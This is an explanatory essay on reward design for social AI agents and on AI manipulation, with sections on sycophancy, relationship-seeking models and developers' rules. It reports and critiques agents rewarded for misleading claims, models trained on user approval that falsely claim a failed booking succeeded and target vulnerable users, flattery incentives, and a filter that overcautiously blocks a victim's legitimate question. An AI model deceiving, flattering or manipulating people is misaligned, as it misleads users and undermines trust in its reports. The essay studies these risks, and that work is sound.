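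However, goals and relationships don't always conflict. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests on the hard set, an agent rewarded only for relationships scored 7.24 on goals and 3.61 on relationships, while an agent rewarded only for goals scored 7.21 on goals and 2.49 on relationships. Partners in SOTOPIA seem to give more to characters they like, so kindness often works there. The conflict is sharper when the other side doesn't welcome the goal. If Ana's agent has to tell an employer that she is turning down an offer, the employer won't want to hear it, however good the rapport between them.

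### Rewarding progress at each turn

Sotopia-RL can't give a harmful utterance less than nothing on the goal dimension, because neither the final goal score nor the credit is ever negative. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, instead have a judge score the goal from 0 to 10 before and after each reply. If the score was *s* and changes by *g*, the reward is:

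(1 + *g* / (10 − *s*)) / 2 if the reply helped or made no difference

(1 + *g* / *s*) / 2 if it did harm

A reply that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5. Raising the score from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance to 10 and earns 0.75, while raising it from 2 to 4 earns only 0.625. Lowering it from 6 to 3 earns 0.25.

Since judge models can give different scores to nearly identical conversations, small changes in *s* may be noise. The agent therefore writes several replies to the same message. If their goal scores differ enough, it learns from the goal reward. Otherwise, it learns from a reward for how well each reply follows a strategy the agent wrote beforehand. A further factor penalises the agent for repeating its previous remark.

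After this training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 8.78 on the full set and 7.65 on the hard set, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. These are the highest scores in the study, ahead of Sotopia-RL's 8.31 and 7.17 with the same partner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training rewards, so the agent didn't simply learn what GPT-4o scores highly.

Wang, Chong and colleagues also ask whether such agents learn to understand people or just find phrases that win. They conclude that writing a strategy first keeps the agent from relying on such phrases, because scores rose and three linguistics graduates preferred the agent's strategies and replies in a sample of 50 situations. But an agent with a good stock of phrases could get the same results. A better test would use partners on whom the usual phrases fail, just as the maze with a gap in its wall distinguished planning from a shortcut.

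### Saying less

None of these rewards include the time that talking takes from the other person. Gong and colleagues train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to achieve more with fewer words. For each message it writes, a larger model suggests two alternatives. One conveys the same message in fewer words, and the other may change the approach, for example by accepting a constraint the partner has mentioned. A simulated partner answers the original and each alternative. The method then picks the alternative with the most progress per token (a word or part of a word), and the larger model uses it to guide the small model's training.

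"Progress" here means how much more predictable the exact wording of the agent's goal becomes after the partner's reply. If Noah says he would love to watch a comedy, the words "persuade Noah to watch a comedy" become easier to predict. But they might also become easier to predict if he says he refuses to watch a comedy. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reward an agreement that remains ambiguous.

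On the full SOTOPIA set, the trained agent scored 5.61 on goals, the highest of the eight methods compared, and used 281 tokens per conversation. The published Sotopia-RL model scored 4.79 and used 1,104 tokens. But the trained agent scored only 0.82 on relationships. A method that learns from preferred stretches of conversation scored 1.49 on relationships and 5.28 on goals, using 436 tokens. Some words that don't help achieve a goal may help make a conversation pleasant.

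The saving also covers only the agent's own words. The trained agent took slightly more turns than the untrained one (14.2 compared with 13.1), so its partner had to answer more often. On a set of two-person AgentSense scenarios, though, both the agent's words and the number of messages fell, while the share of goals achieved rose from 48% to 54%.

### Credit for a misleading statement

Yu and colleagues explain that the quality of an utterance is only loosely related to success, since an agent in a negotiation might get a better deal by making a misleading claim. They instruct GPT-4o to assign credit by considering how critical an utterance was to the result, "not the quality of the utterance itself", so a misleading claim that works can earn full credit.

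Suppose Donovan falsely tells Noah that the thriller Noah wanted to see has sold out, instead of offering him tea. Noah happily agrees to the comedy. Donovan's scores are the same as before, except that he no longer loses a point for buying tea, so his average rises from 3.1 to 3.3. The judge would have to deduct more than one point under social rules for the honest offer to score higher. That deduction wouldn't affect training, because the reward leaves out social rules, and the lie could earn the same 0.57 as the offer of tea. The relationship score wouldn't fall either, because the conversation ends before Noah can find out about the lie and think less of Donovan.

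Yu and colleagues answer this worry only indirectly. They argue that rewarding several dimensions makes it harder to exploit any one of them. They report that the trained agent was no more likely than the imitation-trained one to continue a text with toxic language, and that it answered a set of moral questions equally well. Its social-rules score on the full set barely changed, from −0.06 to −0.08. None of these results shows whether the agent told the truth in its negotiations. The social-rules score comes closest, but a judge can catch a lie only if it conflicts with the transcript or with what the judge knows about the characters. Yu and colleagues warn that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

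The later methods have the same gap. None of SocialRL's six dimensions covers honesty, although an utterance can lose points for contradicting something said earlier. Wang, Chong and colleagues recommend telling users that they are talking to a machine, and advise against optimising for emotional persuasion. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the training goals, many of which are to persuade somebody. Gong and colleagues warn that a measure of private goals can miss coercion and unreliable commitments, and that simulated results provide no assurance about conversations with real people.

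A reasonable defence of SOTOPIA as a test of role-playing is that bluffing is a normal part of bargaining, no real Noah gets hurt, and a simulation without lies would be a poor model of social life. The same defence is much less convincing for the training, because a model that has learned to win by misleading simulated partners might later write to employers on Ana's behalf.

A more direct remedy would be to give no credit for any statement the speaker knows is false. The model that assigns credit in Sotopia-RL already receives the agent's background, so it could check some claims against that. A fixed penalty would be less reliable, for the same reason that a fixed bonus for trustworthiness fails when the stakes are high. But even a strict rule against false statements would let Donovan mislead people by saying, truthfully, that tickets for the thriller are selling fast when he knows plenty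 are left.

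## Reaching a social goal by changing the person

Unlike a box that a robot lifts, a person has beliefs and desires that can change in response to what others say. An agent whose goal is to be liked or trusted can therefore either earn that attitude or produce it without earning it, by influencing what the person believes and wants.

### Why flattery can win

Suppose Ana rates each letter her agent drafts from 1 to 5 stars, and the agent's reward is her rating minus a penalty for effort. A routine letter gets 3 stars, and the agent has time for one extra step. It can research the employer, which improves the letter and raises the rating to 4, with a penalty of 0.6. Or it can tell Ana that any school would be lucky to have her, which also raises the rating to 4, with a penalty of only 0.1. The reward is 3.4 for research and 3.9 for flattery, so the agent flatters her.

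Ana might recognize the flattery when the rejections arrive. If the probability that she does and then drops her rating to 1 is *d*, flattery yields 3.9 − 3*d*. It remains the better choice as long as *d* is below 1/6, which is plausible because employers rarely explain their rejections.

Giving the agent a social preference weight on Ana's payoff doesn't help if the agent estimates that payoff from her star rating, because the weight then multiplies a 4 in both cases. This is the pointers problem in a commercial setting, since the agent optimizes for her estimate of how well she is doing.

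Flattery can mislead Ana about one letter, and over months it can also change what she wants from the app. She may come to open it mainly for the praise and judge letters by how they make her feel. Her 5 stars would then be sincere, so asking her whether she is satisfied would not reveal anything wrong.

### Rewards the agent can change

An ordinary MDP can't describe this, because its reward function is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and the same event can have a different reward under each θ. Evaluating the agent therefore requires choosing which θ to use.

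In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first showing has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later showing has a reward of +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, *n* showings add up to 100(*n* − 2). This total is positive after more than two showings, so a system that maximizes it will always convert Bob if the future is long enough. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

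They define a policy as influencing Bob if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states he will pass through, compared with an agent that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences him. They prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, judging each moment by the person's state at the time creates this incentive whenever the changed person would yield a higher average reward and the agent plans far enough ahead.

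Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It rules out gradual attempts to change a person, but clickbait and praising Ana's letter each take only one step. An agent that looks only one step ahead also doesn't account for the trust it later loses by using clickbait.

The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether influence is bad. Bob's numbers could equally describe a pupil who hates algebra at first and comes to love it, and most people would want a tutor to cause that change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts about the situation that the formal model leaves out.

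### What counts as manipulation

One of those facts is how the agent causes the change. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) collect four criteria from earlier definitions of manipulation and explain why each is hard to apply.

| Criterion | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people raise the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on the incentive, or may manipulate by chance without one |
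| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning how its conduct affects its objective? | Nobody can easily read a language model's plans |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | People may not know, and asking them can suggest the answer |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Nobody observes what would otherwise have happened |

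Ana's flattering agent clearly has the incentive. Its influence is covert if she takes the praise for an honest opinion, and harmful if a weak letter loses her a post. Intent is harder to establish, but one test would be to change how Ana responds. If she stopped enjoying praise and the agent found another way to please her without further training, that would suggest planning. A robot that drops bottles on purpose to lower someone's trust has the incentive, plans its influence and acts covertly, even if it spares the person some broken glass.

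Covertness is the most popular of the four criteria, but it misses some obvious cases. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of guilt trips in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), where the victim may know what the other person is doing and give in anyway. They accept covertness as a good proxy that sometimes fails. Harm is a difficult criterion to apply because people disagree about what counts as harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia. Many people would call that a benefit, while others would say that bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm.

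Intent matters most in law, because the EU's AI Act restricts purposefully manipulative techniques. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could take a chatbot's intention from its designers, the product's purpose or the user, or could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence. Foreseeability seems the most workable test, because a company that trains a chatbot on ratings can know in advance that flattery raises them, whether or not anyone there wanted the chatbot to flatter people.

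### What training on approval has produced

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models using approval from simulated users who asked for things like emotional support or help with a booking. Some models learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, and some encouraged harmful habits in users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

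The models in those experiments are now old, and no real people took part. The experiments showed that training on approval can produce manipulation nobody asked for, much as rewards for winning a negotiation can favour misleading remarks. They don't show how often this happens in products.

Real products have shown a milder form, sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic, and explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al.) reported experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's responses more highly and were more willing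 to use it again, so training a model on their ratings would encourage more sycophancy.

In 2026, Jain and colleagues found that giving models more context from earlier interactions often makes them more sycophantic. This is a problem for anyone building an agent for long relationships, because the agent needs that context to avoid asking Ana the same questions every month.

### Trials of relationship-seeking AI

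The best evidence on how such behaviour affects people over time comes from two trials with 3,534 people in total. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model used relationship-seeking behaviour, which is behaviour intended to build a personal bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure.

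They controlled it with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. From thousands of pairs of responses, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal, the researchers learned a fixed list of numbers to add at one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-70B:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how warm or cold the model is. The trials used five values: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), +0.5 and +1 (warmest). Instructing the model to be warm would have been easier, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users demanded a different manner, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, even at values of λ beyond those in the trials. The scores of models that had only been told how to behave fell by about 4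 points.

In the repeated-exposure trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-exposure trial, another 1,506 had one session and answered a survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a dose, to emotional topics or political debates, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. They didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between doses are much stronger evidence than comparisons between one session and many.

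The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. The first five rows are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | the gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | no clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
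| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | measured before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | measured before and after |
| Social health | +0.04, not significant | measured before and after |

People tired of the warm models and gradually came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at parting, which the researchers call separation distress, showed the opposite trend. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting and liking no longer moving together, a pattern known from addiction research. They don't claim that the average participant was addicted.

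An agent rewarded for attachment would have scored well over the month, because Ana would have felt sadder to leave it each week, while feeling less understood by it. Rewarding first impressions would also have trained the agent badly, since the 11-point advantage in the first session was mostly gone by the twentieth. Companies usually train on ratings from single, short interactions.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Among the models the researchers tested that were released in 2025, the median score on the same scale was 0.28. Relationship-seeking had increased since 2023 across the 100 models they compared, so products were moving towards the dose with the largest effect.

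Warmth is very unlikely to have caused a large average benefit or harm to emotional health over four weeks, since the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. Warm models lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this effect shrank too. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the political debaters had improved, while people assigned to emotional topics had not got worse. That suggests a missed benefit more than harm, though this comparison is one of the weaker ones.

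Averages can hide people who fare badly, so the researchers sorted participants by how their own liking and sadness changed. They found that 23% came to like the model less while feeling sadder about leaving it. Warm models made this more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one. When people also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11. Some of the 23% probably fit this pattern by chance, because four weekly answers about sadness give a noisy trend, but chance alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was more common with warm models.

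Warmth also moved people's view of the AI 14 points towards friend on a scale from tool to friend. It raised their agreement that AI systems really are conscious by 5 points, an effect that was absent after a single session.

### What four weeks with one model cannot show

The trial doesn't show what happens after a year. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and nobody knows whether it would have faded a month later. The researchers also didn't follow up to see whether people sought out companion apps. The closest thing to a behavioural test was an optional goodbye at the end, which took extra time. Overall, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm doses combined than for the cold ones.

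The participants were also paid to talk for a set time at a set dose. Pay was the same at every dose, so it can't explain the differences between doses, but it may explain some of the general sadness when the study ended. People who choose a companion and talk to it for hours might respond differently. Mirsky and colleagues mention research that links heavier voluntary use of chatbots to greater dependence, but that research can't show whether the use caused the dependence or lonely people used chatbots more.

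Another limit is that the steering vector raised sycophancy along with warmth. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials stayed within ±1, but the warm models were probably also more flattering, so some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking could come from the model agreeing with users. All the results also come from one model, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and from adults in one country.

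### The case for warmth

None of this shows that a warm agent is bad for people. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, improved mood or eased suicidal thoughts. Someone who is housebound or newly bereaved, or who can't tell anyone nearby about a problem, may have no human conversation for the agent to displace. The trial had no group that went without AI, and it recruited from the general population, so it provides little evidence about the people who might benefit most.

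The fading of early excitement doesn't show that something is wrong either, since it also happens in good marriages. Nearly half the participants (45%) came to like the model more and to miss it more, as one would hope in a healthy relationship. Adults also spend time on many things that don't improve their scores on a loneliness questionnaire. If Ana enjoys ten friendly minutes after a day of rejections, she doesn't have to justify them by showing a measurable improvement.

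These arguments support warmth much better than they support flattery. A friend can be kind to Ana and still tell her that her letter is weak. Perhaps builders can train an agent to be warm without flattering, but the steering vector suggests that the two occur together unless someone works to separate them. The arguments are also weaker for an agent whose maker earns more the longer Ana uses it.

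### Helping one person manipulate another

An agent can also help its user influence another person instead of influencing the user. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents 110 test prompts. In half of them, the user wants to keep someone emotionally hooked, hide inconsistencies in a false identity, or make an urgent request for money seem reasonable. In the other half, the user is the target of such behaviour and wants to recognise the danger or set limits.

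Generic caution fails on such a test because an agent that refuses to discuss secrecy and dependency turns away the person who most needs help. Treating everything as ordinary relationship advice also fails, because it helps the manipulator. The tested agent, a small llama3.2 model running locally, gave harmful help on 69% of the manipulators' prompts and 2% of the victims'. A general instruction to be safe lowered the rate for manipulators' prompts only to 60%. With that instruction, the agent tended to soften the wording but leave the manipulative aim intact.

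Tan and colleagues then added a filter that replaced a reply with a refusal if a judge model found clear harmful help or a tactic such as isolation or identity deception. Harmful help fell to zero, but the result is less convincing because the same judge chose what to block and scored the outcome. A second judge also found no harmful help after filtering, but it had found harm in only 36% of the manipulators' unfiltered cases, about half as many as the first. Three human raters also often disagreed about harm (Krippendorff's α was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement).

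In the main test, the filter was also told which users were manipulators. Without that information, it still caught the harmful replies and blocked only one reply to a victim, who had asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative by saying that no one else understood her. The blocked reply had analysed the manipulation correctly. The mistake is understandable because explaining a tactic and teaching it use much the same words, but it could seriously harm a real victim.

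The benchmark provides little evidence about large commercial assistants, which get far more safety training than a small local model. But it exposes a gap in most definitions of a helpful agent. If Ana's agent adopts her goals as a friend would, and Ana wants Clara to depend on her, the agent has a social goal it can reach only by changing Clara.

### Telling people about the tactics

If manipulation gets much of its power from being hidden, exposing the tactics should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a hidden and harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, suspect replies carried labels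 that participants could open to see the tactic and its motive.

Everyone rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. People who got the warnings also trusted the agent's intentions much less, but their intention to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics. In 40% of their messages they carried on without pushback, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives.

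The warnings were accurate because the system could read the agent's plan, in which the agent named its tactic before writing each reply. A product would have no such plan to read. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's answers hardly matched either of theirs. An agent that has learned to flatter through training on ratings may not form a plan.

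The study also had no honest agent. Participants who see warnings may discount everything the agent tells them, which is right if the agent is manipulative but harmful if the detector has wrongly flagged a good adviser. The study lasted only one session, and over time people might learn to ignore the labels, as they do with other security warnings. Still, a 12-point difference is large, and the warnings produced it by telling people what was going on, without suggesting how to respond.

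### Penalising changes in what people want

Warnings don't remove the agent's incentive to change people. A builder could instead remove it by penalising the agent for changing them. The first difficulty is choosing a baseline to measure change against. Penalising any change from how Ana is today would punish an agent for keeping her informed, since people who read the news change their minds. Carroll and colleagues instead compare her with how she would have developed without the agent, which is fairer but has to be estimated because it can't be observed.

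Even a perfect estimate would leave a harder problem, which is that a strict penalty also forbids helpful influence. If Ana's agent tells her about the two schools that train career changers, she may start applying to them. The penalty forbids this because her beliefs and wishes would not have changed in this way without the agent. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies a complete ban on influence.

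In a gentler version, the agent plans as if its words had no effect on what Ana likes, so it sees no reason to try to change her taste. It could still change her taste by accident, and it wouldn't notice the damage. This version also wouldn't stop the first kind of flattery, which works as long as she enjoys the praise today.

### Aiming at what people endorse over time

Another remedy is to let the person judge the influence at the right moment. Suppose Ana's agent can do nothing, tell her about the schools, or talk her into being content with warehouse work. The table gives the value of each option to Ana as she is now and as she would be if the agent persuaded her to be content.

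| The agent | Ana now | Contented Ana |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| tells her about the schools | +5 | +1 |
| talks her into contentment | −3 | +8 |

If the agent asks Ana at the end whether she is glad, it does best by talking her into contentment, because she answers after it has changed her, and it scores 8. This objective restricts the agent least of all, and Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles it.

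If the agent follows Ana's current wishes, it tells her about the schools. But following a person's earlier wishes can also do harm. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition urges him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. If someone already has a harmful outlook when such an agent first learns their wishes, it will work to preserve that outlook.

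Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious alternative, in which the agent may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent picks one that no other policy beats for every version. In the table, this rules out persuading Ana but permits telling her about the schools. If contented Ana instead found talk of schools slightly unsettling and valued it at −1, the agent could not mention them. A version of Ana who would exist only if the agent manipulated her would then prevent it from helping the real Ana.

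Asking what Ana would want if she were calm and fully informed could break the tie, but somebody would still have to decide what that is. Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives and some others, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help each other in acceptable ways every day without having solved the problem.

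### Looking after the relationship

Socioaffective alignment starts with the relationship between user and AI rather than a choice between the user's selves. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues introduced the term in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), before the trial results were available. They argue that a user and an AI system shape each other's behaviour and preferences over time, so the system should support basic needs such as autonomy, competence and connection with other people, and not merely satisfy the preferences the relationship has produced.

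Long-term wellbeing is the right thing to watch, but an agent can't easily learn from it. In the four-week trial, the warm and cold models had indistinguishable effects on emotional health, so training on that measure would have given the agent almost no signal. Engagement ratings gave a clear signal from the first day. Long-term wellbeing is therefore more useful for deciding whether to release or withdraw a system than for rewarding it after each conversation.

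A different approach borrows norms from human roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Brian Earp and colleagues argue that what an AI system may do should depend on the relationship it is in, as it does for people. We expect a tutor to change what a pupil believes and a therapist to disrupt a patient's habits, but we would object if a shop assistant did either. These norms distinguish the algebra pupil's case from Bob's, which were indistinguishable in the mathematics.

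But roles are less clear for a general assistant, which may be Ana's editor at six and her confidant at ten. The role can also shift without anyone deciding to change it, as it did for the participants who came to see a warm model as more of a friend. If a friend is allowed more influence than a clerical assistant, an agent could gain that permission by being charming. The builder would have to fix the role in advance rather than let it depend on how attached the user has become.

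### The developers' own rules

Two large developers have written rules of this sort. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them not to be sycophantic. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section applies even when the user regards the assistant as a companion.

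Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out flattery and optimising for engagement. It allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If somebody depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution treats reluctance to disclose an attempt to influence someone as a warning sign of manipulation. It also permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which covers guilt trips that a test for covertness alone would miss.

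Both sets of rules leave room for warmth, which seems right given the evidence. For Ana, they would permit encouragement after a rejection and forbid calling a weak letter brilliant. They are much vaguer about cases in between, such as an agent remembering her birthday, which is considerate but also gives her a reason to come back.

But written rules don't remove an incentive in training. If a company trains its model on Ana's stars as well as on such rules, flattery still earns 3.9 stars and research 3.4, so a penalty for flattery works only if it averages more than 0.5 stars. If a judge model catches one flattering remark in five, each penalty has to exceed 2.5 stars. The judge would also have to distinguish flattery from deserved praise. Otherwise, it would teach the agent to withhold both.
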